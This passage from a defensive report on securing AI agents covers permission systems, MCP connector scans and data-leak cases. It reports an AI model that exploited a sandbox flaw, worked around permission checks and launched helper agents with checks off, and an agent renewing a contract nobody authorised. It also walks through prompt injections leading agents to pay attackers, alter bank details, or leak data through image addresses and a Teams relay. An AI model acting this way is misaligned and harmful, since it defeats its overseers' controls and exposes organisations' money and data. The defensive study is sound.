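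NOMOS takes its rules from the company's written policy instead. Its rule for the bank allows payments only to accounts that the user named or that appear in the transaction history. This stopped every payment to the attacker, but it also blocked payment of the genuine bill, whose account number appeared only in the file. In 8 of 288 cases, the agent still followed the injected text and paid somebody already in the history, which the policy allows.

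Google DeepMind's CaMeL deals with the same problem by tracking where each piece of data came from. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and a second model reads untrusted material but can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, records the origin of every value and checks it against a policy before each call. A payment whose recipient came from a stranger's email can then fail the check even if the agent is allowed to make payments. CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks, but *ToolFence* (2026) found it much slower than lighter defences. It is slow because the model has to write a program for each task. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds that CaMeL checks each call separately, so it can miss harm that comes from a sequence of calls.

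*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) deals with a different danger, an MCP server that is itself malicious or hijacked. It gives each server a manifest that lists the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or using the network. The server then runs in a container (a sealed environment on the host machine) that allows only the listed kinds of access, and only to the folders and addresses that the user approves.

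AgentBound was tested on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from public collections. According to the paper's account of each case, it stopped the attack on eight, missed it on five, and stopped part of a mixed attack on the last. It blocked a maps server that secretly switched to another address, because that address was not on the list of allowed addresses. It could not stop an attack by a clock server whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, because the transfer went through a permitted tool. The container added under half a second at start-up and less than a millisecond per operation.

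### Small permissions that add up

A company might try to limit the damage an agent can do by splitting its powers among several weaker agents. Alhindi tested this with an invented accounts team in which one agent read supplier email, another checked invoices, others approved and made payments, and a coordinator kept the list of payees. Each agent followed Meta's "Rule of Two", which allows an agent at most two of three things: exposure to untrusted text, access to private data, and the power to change things or send information out.

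The team as a whole still broke the rule, because the agents passed text to one another. A hostile note in a supplier's email reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of them the coordinator changed the supplier's bank account to the attacker's. No money went out during those runs, but the next payment would have gone to the attacker's account. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a small program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the note reached none of the agents.

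This fix works when the business needs a few fixed fields. A support agent often has to read the customer's own words, so it can't rely on the fix for every ticket.

### Who writes the rules

All of these systems need somebody to decide what each task requires, which tends to be harder in practice than in the tests. Alhindi took the permissions from AgentDojo's model solutions and acknowledges that this is a best case. A real administrator has to grant permissions before knowing what users will ask for.

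Bühler and colleagues measured the work more directly. Two of them spent eight hours each writing manifests for 24 servers, or about 20 minutes per server. A language model can produce a first draft, and generating manifests for 296 servers cost under $100. They report 80.9% accuracy for these drafts, based on asking the developers of 96 servers to check them. Most didn't reply, and the figure appears to represent 17 acceptances out of 21 verdicts. More reassuringly, the generated manifests agreed with the handwritten ones on 96% of individual entries. But a manifest covers only broad kinds of access, and writing rules about recipients or customer records takes more knowledge of the business.

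Rules written by a language model can also contain errors that stop an agent from doing any work. When Yu and colleagues had a model turn an airline's policy into rules, 37% of the candidate rules had structural defects. For instance, the model turned "Authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. Simple checks against the list of tools caught such errors. The researchers also ran finished rules against records of past conversations. During development, this exposed a rule that would have refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in tasks the agent had completed correctly.

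### Do tight permissions make agents useless?

Restrictions measurably reduced what agents could do, but in most tests the agents remained useful. These results count against the objection, raised by people who deploy agents, that a tightly restricted agent can't do enough to be worth having.

| Restriction | Tested by | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the functions a task needs | Alhindi | 48% to 7% | 68% to 58% |
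| Progent | Shi and colleagues | 39.9% to 1.0% | 79.4% to 76.3% |
| Progent | Yu and colleagues | 46.5% to 5.6% | 79.2% to 62.5% |
| NOMOS | Yu and colleagues | 46.5% to 0.0% | 79.2% to 70.8% |
| CaMeL, main configuration | Its developers | Nearly all stopped | 84% to 77% |

These figures are imprecise. Alhindi calls the 10-point loss statistically insignificant, but with only 37 tasks the test could easily miss a real loss of that size. Yu and colleagues used 16 tasks, and their interval for Progent's loss runs from 4 to 31 points. They were also promoting a rival system, though they disclose the differences between the set-ups. They cite losses of 3 to 32 points for CaMeL, depending on the model.

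The worst result for the restrictions comes from *INFUSE* (2026), which adapted Progent and a simplified form of CaMeL to agents that work through a command line. Progent cut task completion by 64% to 75% in relative terms on three of four models, and neither system measurably improved security. The adaptations may have been poor, and *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to these versions. But a plausible reason for the result is that a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything. A rule can be much more specific when the tool is called "pay bill" and has a field for the recipient.

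Handwritten rules did much better. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), no attacks succeeded against Progent when it used handwritten rules, and its agent still completed 88.5% of office tasks while under attack. Good rules therefore depend partly on someone who knows the work having time to write them.

Yu and colleagues also found that the loss occurs mainly in tasks where the agent learns whom to pay or write to from something it has read. A company can identify those tasks beforehand and have a person confirm the recipient, which takes some labour, but the task still gets done. In the tests, by contrast, a refused call counts as a failure if the agent can't work around it.

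An undefended agent also completes fewer tasks when attacked, because the attack can distract it from the user's request. Under attack, the agent completed 64.9% of the banking tasks without NOMOS and 67.4% with it.

### Asking a person

Organisations usually rely on human approval for actions that no rule can judge, and people approve most of what they see. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they would accept an attack, because nearly all prompts are harmless and even a perfectly careful reviewer would accept nearly all of them. A more useful measure is how many planted malicious requests people catch during ordinary work, which an organisation can test with its own staff.

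Other figures from Anthropic suggest that people tire of being asked for approval. New users let Claude Code run without any approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Some experienced users may have learned when the agent is reliable, but approval prompts are a weak control when people turn them off as they gain experience.

People ignore some browser warnings more than others. In a 2013 study, Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about website certificates, which were often false alarms, but fewer than a quarter of its warnings about malware and phishing. This is a reason for agents to ask users for approval rarely, and only about things that matter.

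Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code, because commands confined to safe folders and network addresses no longer needed approval. Progent limits prompts by asking only when an update would expand its rules, which happened in 6% of updates. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, attack success fell to zero. That reviewer was taking part in an experiment and looking for bad rules, so a busy employee would probably do worse.

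Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside tester saw Mythos exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic's internal monitoring also detected the model working around broken permission checks and, very rarely, launching helper agents with the checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. They still show why an agent's own account should not be able to turn off its checks.

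### New permissions for the support agent

The support desk from the first section can apply most of this without special software. The essential change is that the ticket system, not the model, determines which customer a request concerns.

| Permission | On the first day | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | One service account | The agent's own account, plus a credential for each ticket |
| Customer data | Any query on any record | A lookup tool that returns the record of the ticket's verified sender |
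| Write access | Creates and shares any document | Writes draft replies and attaches manuals from a fixed list |
| Credential lifetime | No expiry | One hour, or until the ticket closes |
| Preapproval | Reading, querying and sharing | Reading the open ticket, looking up its sender and drafting |
| Human approval | A click before any email | A click before an email, which can go only to the ticket's sender |
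| Sandboxing | None | A container opens attachments, with no network access and no view of the client's settings |
| Authorisation check | At start-up | The database compares the credential with the ticket on every call |

Even if the model follows every instruction in the stranger's PDF, it can't collect the details of all business customers, because the lookup tool has no field for a customer's name or number. The database returns only the stranger's own record, if there is one. The model also can't share a document with the stranger's address, because the sharing tool has been removed. If the stranger opened 1,000 tickets, the lookup could still return only that same record.

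An attacker can still obtain some data. The model can put anything it has read into the draft reply, including a colleague's internal notes on the ticket, and a hurried support worker may send it. If the attacker has taken over a real customer's mailbox, the ticket system will treat the attacker as that customer, and the reply can disclose the customer's address and order history. Identity checks on the mailbox would have to prevent this, because the agent is acting within its permissions.

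The draft can also mislead the worker, who has far more access than the agent. If the agent adds a note that "the customer's identity has been confirmed, please issue the refund", the worker may act on it and become the confused deputy. The client can reduce this risk by showing the worker the database's record of the sender's status beside the model's text. Notes that the agent saves on the ticket could carry the hostile instruction to any other agent that reads them later, as happened in Alhindi's accounts team. The host machine can still open connections to any address, so the limits on external sharing have to address that.

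The company loses some useful functions. Workers can no longer ask the agent whether other customers have reported the same fault, though a tool that returns only the number of matching tickets would restore most of that. Customers who write from an unfamiliar address will have to wait for a person. Before switching over, the company can measure the loss by replaying a few hundred old tickets under both sets of permissions and counting the ones the restricted agent can no longer finish.

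## Connectors: scans of agent configurations and tool servers

The permissions in the previous section restrict the tools that a company knows about, but a new connector can add dozens more, and the program behind an approved tool can change. Researchers who scanned public agent configurations in September 2026 found that about a quarter of those with MCP connectors did not specify a fixed version for at least one server, so the server's publisher largely decides what code the agent will run next.

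### What happens when someone adds a connector

A connector leads either to a remote server, which somebody else usually runs on the internet, or to a local one, a program that the agent client starts on its own machine. The current rules for signing in to remote servers are in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision. They follow the OAuth standard:

1. The client sends the server a request without a credential. The server refuses it and points the client to an authorisation server, the service that signs people in and issues tokens. The refusal may also list the scopes that the client needs.
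2. The client identifies itself to the authorisation server and opens a page in the user's browser.
3. The user signs in, reads a consent screen and approves.
4. The authorisation server sends back a one-time code, which the client exchanges for an access token. It may add a refresh token, which lets the client obtain new access tokens without asking the user again.
5. The client sends the access token with every request. It asks the server for its list of tools and gives the model each tool's name, description and input format.

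All of this is optional. A server that accepts calls from anyone also complies with the protocol.

Under these rules, a token works on only one server. The client names the server when it requests the token, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other service and must not pass them on. A malicious server therefore can't use a token it receives to access another server that follows the rules. These rules would not have prevented the Salesloft Drift theft, because the intruder used each token on the service it was meant for.

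The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to keep refresh tokens confidential, but each client's developer decides where to store them. The specification recommends that local servers skip the sign-in steps and read their credentials from environment variables, which the client or operating system passes to a program when it starts. An administrator who sets those variables in the client's configuration file leaves the credentials there in plain text, and people copy and share such files.

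A local server may also start without any service showing a consent screen. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires clients with one-click installation to show the exact command in full, warn that it runs code on the user's machine, and wait for approval. Few office workers could judge whether such a command is safe. Errico and colleagues point out that people think they are connecting an agent to Slack when they are running a stranger's program with their own access. When they wrote in 2025, Slack had no official MCP server, but anyone could install the unofficial package `slack-mcp-server`.

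### What the consent screen leaves out

A consent screen normally lists scopes, not tools. Somebody who approves "write files" may not know whether the server uses that scope to save a draft or to delete a folder.

The client may also request more than it needs. If the server's refusal names no scopes, the client falls back to requesting every scope the server advertises. That list is meant to be minimal, but the Model Context Protocol guidance names publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. A client that follows the rules can therefore end up requesting full access from a poorly configured server, and the user's approval is then the only safeguard. The guidance defends the fallback on the grounds that a general-purpose client can't know which scopes a task needs. That is reasonable for the maker of a client, but an organisation knows what its agent is for and can set the scopes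 itself.

The name on the screen also may not identify the program making the request. When a client runs on the user's own machine, a malicious program there can impersonate a trusted client, and the user will see that client's name.

A server can add tools after the user has given approval. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lets clients find out by subscribing to change notices or by fetching the tool list again when their saved copy expires. If the token's existing scopes cover the new tool, no new consent screen appears. If the tool needs a scope that the token lacks, the server refuses the call, and the client should ask the user to approve a new token that includes it. The new token must also keep all the earlier scopes, so an agent's access tends to grow with use, and nothing in this process reduces it.

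CIS's MCP guide tells organisations to refuse new tools by default, but Errico and colleagues wrote that almost all client programs enabled new tools automatically. If a server added a tool for deleting code repositories, agents using those programs would have access to it immediately.

The official GitHub server alone offered more than 90 tools in 2025, according to Errico and colleagues, and their descriptions took up over 46,000 tokens (word fragments) of the model's input. The tools included some for deleting files and the logs of automated jobs, as well as one for reading proposed code changes. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) adds that users gave this server blanket access to act for them, so its tools could read private repositories and publish what they found in public ones. An official publisher offers some assurance against malware,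 but the server's default tools may not suit the job.

### What public configurations declare

In *Scanning the Harness* (2026), Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues at Red Hat measured how often published agent configurations have such weaknesses. They found 9,295 candidate repositories on GitHub through topic labels, README files, 30 curated lists and plugin marketplaces. They dropped 3,065 with no agent configuration, 1,633 with only instruction files, 1,322 with too little besides instruction files, and about a hundred others, mostly duplicates and failed scans.

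Of the remaining 3,171 repositories, 511 were collections of skills (packaged instructions for an agent, sometimes with scripts). The other 2,660 were "setups" that combined at least two kinds of component, such as skills and MCP connectors.

| Declaration | Setups | Share of all setups | Share of setups with that kind of component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP package without a fixed version | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% of 1,063 |
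| Broad preapproval to run programs, in settings | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% of 533 |
| Broad preapproval of tools, in a skill | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% of 1,988 |
| Any of these | 409 | 15.4% | |

An unpinned package typically comes from a line that starts a server through npx, a program that fetches and runs JavaScript packages, without specifying a version. npx may reuse a copy it already has, so the version can change at an unplanned time. A typical broad preapproval is `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run any Python program without asking. In Claude Code, a skill's preapproval lasts only until the user's next message.

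For a company that already uses connectors, 24.5% is the more relevant figure, because a setup without an MCP connector can't have an unpinned one. The counts for each problem add up to 428, which is 19 more than the number of setups affected, so at most 19 setups had more than one problem. Checking versions alone would have missed most of the broad preapprovals.

The researchers checked their findings with a separate script, which re-examined the flagged repositories and confirmed 8,435 of 8,549 findings. They used a language model to judge cases that depended on context, such as whether an unpinned server was part of a template not meant to be run unchanged. One researcher then reviewed 743 pairs of one repository and one rule by hand, and agreed with the recorded label in 93.3% of them.

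Agreement was much lower, at 70.7%, on the 157 cases that the model had judged. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.23 for those cases. However, the disputed cases barely affect the total. When Kapner and colleagues also counted missing descriptions and format errors, 17.9% of setups had a problem. That share would have been 17.8% if every disputed case were rejected and 18.3% if every one were accepted. A bigger limitation is that the reviewer looked only at cases the scanner had flagged, so nobody knows how many it missed.

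The study measured only what the files declare. In practice, a company policy might override a broad preapproval, a sandbox might contain it, or the owner might have abandoned the project. The sample also favours people who advertise their configurations, and private company setups may be better or worse. The 15.4% figure is therefore good evidence that these declarations are common in configurations that others can copy, but it isn't an estimate of how many companies are exposed.

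### The scanner's mistake about "find"

The researchers also found an error in their own scanner, which treated a rule preapproving the standard `find` command with any options as permission to run anything. `find` searches for files, and its `-exec` option can run another program on each file it finds. But according to Claude Code's documentation, such a rule doesn't preapprove `-exec`, or `-delete`, which removes files.

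Correcting this removed 62 findings. The number of repositories flagged for broad preapproval in settings fell from 83 to 67, so nearly one in five of the original flags in that category was wrong. The second script did not detect the mistake because the same team wrote it with the same assumption. Kapner and colleagues have not tested all the remaining patterns, so similar errors may remain.

Claude Code has other settings that a check could easily misread. `dontAsk` sounds permissive, but it denies any action that would have needed approval. `bypassPermissions` has had no effect in project settings since version 2.1.257, so the same line can be dangerous only on machines running an earlier version.

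A baseline check for an agent therefore has to state which client and version it applies to. Reading the configuration file can show that a version number is missing, but not what a permission means, so the administrator should also test the rule by having the agent attempt a harmless version of the forbidden action. The test should be repeated after each client update.

### Whether servers check who is calling

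Even an approved and pinned server may accept calls from the wrong program. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, looked for this flaw in 6,137 MCP servers. Some servers never check authorisation. Many check it once, save the result, and accept later calls from any caller. A smaller number tie the approval to the caller that obtained it. The researchers' tool traced the paths through each server's code from an incoming call to a sensitive operation, looking for an authorisation check along the way. For some servers, it also made live calls to see whether they went through.

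They judged 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, insecure because authorisation was missing, saved or reused. The share was 52% among servers for software developers, which often run commands or change files. Such a server is an example of Hardy's confused deputy. An attacker who can reach it doesn't need to steal a token, because the server already holds one and will use it for anybody.

The harm this weakness can cause depends on who can reach the server. Saving the approval does little damage if one person's client starts the server locally and no other program can send it requests. The danger is greater when several agents share a server or it listens on a network. Huang and colleagues also examined 87 popular MCP-related projects and found that eight (9%) had authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The two percentages come from different samples and tests, but 9%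 is probably a better guide than 46.4% to how often a well-known project has a flaw this serious.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested servers live on the internet. In four rounds in July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 servers and ran a full set of tests on 414. Of those 414, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth. Across the 640, Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to run operating-system commands for callers who had not signed in. The tests also led to reports of 68 vulnerabilities.

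The 91.8% is the share without OAuth among MCP servers that answered an opening request carrying no credential. A server that follows the protocol's sign-in steps may refuse that request, in which case the scan left it out, so the high share is unsurprising. Some servers without OAuth use fixed keys instead, so they aren't open to everyone. Padilla counted the servers that let callers use tools without any credential in only one round, and found 106 of 464 (23%).

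The figure for command-running tools also needs care, because Padilla identified them from their names, descriptions and input formats and sent nothing beyond harmless test commands. Some may run in sealed environments. These tools are still the study's most worrying finding, since a company that puts one on the internet without a login has no other safeguard at the server.

Three days after the third round, 193 of its 464 servers no longer responded. Many were probably experiments or temporary deployments. An organisation's yearly inventory will therefore miss most of the servers its developers start and stop.

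### What scans and live tests can show

| Question | Scan of configuration files | Analysis of server code | Live test from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the owner leave the version open? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the client enforce a declared permission? | Only with that client's documentation | No | No |
| Does the server check the caller? | No | Usually | Yes, if the server answers |
| Does a suspected flaw work in practice? | No | Sometimes | Often |
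| Can the method cover local servers? | Yes | Yes | No |

File scans need few resources and can run before an agent starts, but they are less reliable at detecting problems that depend on several components working together. Kapner and colleagues looked for configurations in which one component read a credential and another sent it over the network. The scanner flagged six repositories, but none contained such a leak.

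A live test can settle some of these questions. Padilla sent one document server a search term written to match every record, and the much larger response showed that the server was passing the text straight to its database. A test of another server was less conclusive. That server had a tool that fetched any web address, so Padilla gave it the internal address where Amazon's cloud machines obtain their credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. Padilla took the delay as confirmation that the server could reach the credentials, but the credential service normally answers in a fraction of a second, so the server may instead have tried the address and given up. The maintainer's fix, an allow list of addresses, was right in either case.

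An organisation can check its own agents more thoroughly than any of these researchers could, because it can read the configuration, sign in to the server as an ordinary user, test both local and remote servers, and inspect the logs. Scanning the files suits daily use, and the organisation can run the live tests after a change to the client, the server or the permissions.

### Settings for connectors

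Expert guidance already includes most of these settings in some form. The scans add evidence that people often leave the defaults in place, and they help in writing the checks. Kapner and colleagues state that nobody has tested whether their recommendations, such as pinning, reduce harm.

| Setting | Required value | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Approved registry | The client can use only servers on the organisation's list | Try to add an unlisted server from an ordinary account; scan the network for others |
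| Pinned versions | An exact version or image fingerprint for every local server | Search the configuration for packages without one; compare with what is running |
| Tool-level allow list | Only the named tools on each server | Have the agent call a tool that is not on the list |
| New tools | Off until somebody approves them | Add a harmless tool to a test server and try to call it |
| Tokens | One per user, or one per task for an agent that works alone | Make calls as two test users and confirm that the service's log tells them apart |
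| Secrets | In a credential store, never in a configuration file | Run a secret scanner over configuration folders and repositories |
| Unused connectors | Removed after 90 days without a call | Sort connectors by last use; confirm that the old token no longer works |

The organisation has to keep its own registry because a listing in the public MCP registry proves little about a server's security. According to Errico and colleagues, publishers need only show that they control a code repository or a web domain, and nobody reviews the code. The organisation's registry should record an owner, a version and a reason for inclusion for each server. VS Code administrators can enforce this registry with a control that GitHub previewed in November 2025. The NSA advises scanning the local network regularly for unapproved servers, though a network scan won't find a local server that communicates only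 with its own client.

Administrators should enforce the list of permitted tools in the client or a gateway, not in the system prompt. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced in July that each request to a remote server now carries the tool's name in a header, a label outside the main message. This makes gateways easier to build, because they can refuse a tool by reading the header. An administrator should test what happens when the header names a permitted tool and the message names a forbidden one. The new revision has an error code for mismatched headers, but a server that doesn't check for a mismatch would run the forbidden tool.

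When a gateway blocks a new tool, it should notify both the user and the administrator. Errico and colleagues recommend a clear "tool unavailable" response and a route for requesting approval. If the call fails without explanation, the agent may look for another way to do the same thing, and the user won't know what to ask for.

Shared tokens cause problems even if nobody steals one. If every employee's agent uses the same token, the service's log shows one identity for all of them, and replacing the token means updating everyone's configuration on the same day. With separate tokens, an administrator can revoke one person's access without affecting anyone else's.

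Removing a connector from the client may leave its token valid at the service, so the administrator has to revoke it there too. The 90-day limit in the table is a judgement, and a connector that staff use only for annual accounts would need an exception. Some limit is still worthwhile, because an unused connector brings no benefit and its token can be stolen.

### The cost of pinning

In September 2025, somebody changed an unofficial MCP server for Postmark, an email delivery service, to secretly copy every message to an outside address. Errico and colleagues report that the package had about 1,500 downloads a week and that users who ran the latest version began leaking email without noticing. An organisation that had pinned an earlier version would have kept the harmless code. A list of permitted tools would not have helped, because it would have included the email-sending tool that users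 wanted.

Pinning covers only some of the ways in which a connector can change.

| Change after approval | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The server adds a tool | The tool-level allow list |
| The server rewrites a tool's description | Comparison with the description on record |
| The publisher changes a local server's code | Pinning |
| The operator changes a remote server's code | No connector setting; narrow scopes limit the damage |

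Tool descriptions can affect an agent's behaviour because they are part of the model's input. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use. The new text led the agent to reveal messages from a separate, trusted WhatsApp connector. A later section covers how to monitor such changes.

A pinned server may still load other packages whose versions are not pinned. Kapner and colleagues note that pinning those requires a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every component.

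The main objection to pinning is that it keeps old flaws in place. MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, had a flaw that let attackers run commands on the machine until its developers fixed it in version 0.14.1. A team that had pinned the previous version would have stayed exposed until someone updated the pin. The insurance data also gives some reason to patch quickly. The NSA notes that many popular MCP servers are no longer maintained, so a team that pins one of those may never get a fix.

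The objection is serious, but it argues against forgetting about pinned versions, not against pinning. An organisation can treat security fixes and ordinary updates differently:

- An inventory records each server's version and owner, and the owner subscribes to its vulnerability notices.
- When a security fix appears, a reviewer compares the old and new code and approves the change within two working days. If that isn't possible, the administrator switches the connector off until it is.
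- Ordinary updates wait two weeks, which gives other users time to discover a malicious release.
- A server without an active maintainer leaves the registry.

The two days and two weeks are guesses, because there appear to be no figures on how often MCP publishers release malicious versions or how quickly attackers exploit old ones. The waiting period also relies on other people installing the update first and checking it, which is plausible for a package with hundreds of thousands of downloads but much less so for one with 50.

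Errico and colleagues go further and want every update to repeat the whole approval process, including a code review, a malware scan and a licence check. For a three-line security fix, that would probably do more harm than good, because the vulnerable version would keep running until the process finished. Reviewing the changes is enough for most updates, and major new versions can go through the full process.

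Reviewing updates is manageable if the number of connectors is small. Ten local servers with two updates each per month require 20 reviews, which take ten hours at half an hour each. At the same rate, 100 servers would take 100 hours a month, more than half of one person's working time. Removing unneeded servers reduces both the review time and the risk.

### The support agent's connectors

Under the new settings, the support desk's registry contains four servers, and the client refuses any others.

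| Connector | Tools on | Examples of tools off |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket system | Read the open ticket | Search all tickets, delete tickets |
| Customer database | Look up the ticket's sender | Run any query, change records |
| Email | Draft a reply; send it to the ticket's sender after a click | Forward messages, search old mail |
| Document store | Attach a manual from the fixed list | Create, share or delete documents |

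The database connector takes the most work. Many official servers offer one general tool that accepts any query, as Snowflake's did when Errico and colleagues examined it. An allow list can only switch such a tool on or off, so the company has to write its own small server with a single lookup tool. The company then has more code to maintain, but this server is the only one of the four whose releases it fully controls.

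These settings mostly repeat the protection that the new permissions already give against the stranger's PDF. They matter more when the tool server itself is the threat. For example, a support worker might install an unofficial email server because it can schedule replies, and that server might copy each message to its author. Tight permissions on the agent would not prevent this, because the server has to receive the reply in order to send it, but the registry would block the installation. If the company's approved email server received a malicious update, the pin would keep the old version in place until a reviewer had seen the change. The company can't pin a server that the email provider runs and has to rely on the provider, but a token that can send mail and not read it would keep the mailbox's older messages out of reach.

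Staff can no longer connect whatever they find useful. Workers who want a translation connector have to ask for it, and if the answer takes three weeks, some will paste tickets into a public translation site. The company can avoid much of this by asking the support team which connectors it needs before the new settings take effect, and reviewing those first.

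## External sharing: reported cases of data and actions leaving the organisation

The support agent now has four approved connectors and a handful of tools, but its host machine can still connect to any address on the internet. Blocking those connections would leave other routes, some of which don't look like sharing. With two documented flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, data could leave in the request to load an image in the assistant's answer. An organisation therefore has to list these routes before it can choose settings for them.

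### The ways out

| Way out | How data can leave | Setting that governs it |
|---|---|---|
| Email and chat | The agent writes to an outsider | Which recipients the sending tool accepts |
| Web requests | The agent puts data in an address it opens or a form it fills in | Allow list of destinations on the host or firewall |
| Rendered links and images | The user's screen loads an image, or the user clicks a link, whose address contains data | Whether the client displays links and remote images |
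| File-sharing permissions | The agent opens a document to an outside account | External sharing in the document store |
| Public links to conversations | A user publishes a chat, which may include what the agent's tools returned | Public links in the provider's console |
| Code repositories | The agent copies private data into public code or comments | Write scope of the repository credential |
| Other agents | The agent passes data to another agent that has a way out | Which agents it can message, and with which fields |
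| The model provider | Prompts and tool results go to the provider for processing | Contract terms, and how much the tools return |

Microsoft (2025) describes covert channels that leak one bit (a yes or a no) at a time, because an outsider can observe whether the agent called a tool. A six-digit security code contains about 20 bits, so 20 such observations could reveal it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls the ways a tool could send data out "almost limitless", which is a good reason to list permitted destinations instead of forbidden ones.

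*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. A hostile email could make the agent collect data from the inbox and send it out in a web request. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated tests. The request came from the provider's servers, so a company's firewall couldn't block it and its monitoring of staff computers could miss it. A company using such an agent has to restrict it in the provider's console or leave the mailbox unconnected.

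### The combination rule

Willison's "lethal trifecta" rule, published in June 2025, is that an attacker can make an agent leak private data if the agent has access to that data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025 in which products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others had this problem. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, but a company that assembles its own agent from several connectors has no vendor to do that for it.

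Willison also wrote that a model would very probably obey a web page that told it to email out private data. The strongest models now resist most such attempts in tests, but an attacker can keep trying. The rule is more useful for describing what is possible than for estimating risk.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which Alhindi's accounts team followed, builds on Willison's rule. It widens the third property to include changing state, such as altering a record or making a payment. Meta wants the limit of two properties per session to stand until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. If a task needs all three, the agent's actions must have a person's approval or another reliable form of supervision. An agent can also change pairs during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

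On its first day, the support agent had all three properties and could share documents without approval, so it broke both rules. It still reads strangers' tickets and some private data, but it can now send an email only after a support worker approves it. This matches Meta's example of an email assistant that can send a message once a person has validated the draft.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) considers a very similar agent, which summarises customer cases and drafts replies. It points out, however, that requiring approval for sending doesn't prevent disclosure through another permitted path. The draft itself could be such a path. If the client displays remote images, a draft containing one can send data to an attacker's server when the worker opens it, before anyone has approved it. The client should therefore show drafts as plain text.

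Suppose the company let the agent correct customer records but blocked every way for it to send data out. An attacker could still submit a ticket that makes the agent overwrite real customers' delivery addresses. Meta's rule covers this case because overwriting a record changes state, but Willison's doesn't because no data leaves.

Neither rule helps much when nobody is attacking. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The agent may be allowed to pay that supplier that amount, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody authorised. If the company treats invoices from approved suppliers as trusted, this agent has only two of Meta's properties, so Meta's rule allows it to act alone. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't sufficiently protect against agents'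 mistakes or excessive privileges. The company could prevent the renewal by limiting the payment tool, for instance by requiring approval for any payment without a matching purchase order.

### EchoLeak and the permitted relay

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*, using the account of Aim Labs, which discovered the flaw. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions that look like ordinary business text. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material, follows the instructions, and puts confidential details in the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, which sends the details outside the organisation.

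Microsoft had several defences against this. A classifier was supposed to catch hostile emails, a filter removed outside links from answers, and an allow list restricted where images could come from. The researchers evaded the classifier and the filter, but the allow list blocked their server. However, the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other web addresses on request, so the data could pass through Teams to any server. One such service on an allow list can give access to the whole internet, so an administrator has to check what each permitted destination will do on request, as well as who runs it.

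Aim Labs had a working attack in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure in June. Microsoft said that no customers were affected. The case shows that a widely used product could leak data in this way, but it didn't involve actual loss.

The discoverers' accounts conflict on whether customers could have prevented the attack. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator's configuration could have stopped it. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* attributes the exposure to Copilot's default configuration and mentions two available settings: excluding external emails from what Copilot reads, and data-loss tags. The conflict may arise because Microsoft's patches reportedly introduced options to restrict the use of external communications (Reddy and Gujral).

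If the option to exclude outside email was available, it should have stopped this attack, since Copilot would never have read the instructions. A support desk couldn't use that option, because its agent has to read messages from outsiders. Data-loss labels would have protected only the files that somebody had labelled.

A year later, in June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed a similar weakness called SearchLeak, which could be used to extract emails, security codes and files after an employee clicked one link. The Next Web notes that ordinary web filters were unlikely to flag the link because it led to a genuine Microsoft address. According to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026), the attack again relied on an image request, this time through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and when Varonis disclosed it there was no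 public evidence that attackers were exploiting it.

*Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon chose a blunter fix for a leak of this kind in its Q assistant and stopped rendering links. An organisation that controls its own client can do the same, and staff can still copy addresses by hand.

### Shared conversations in search engines

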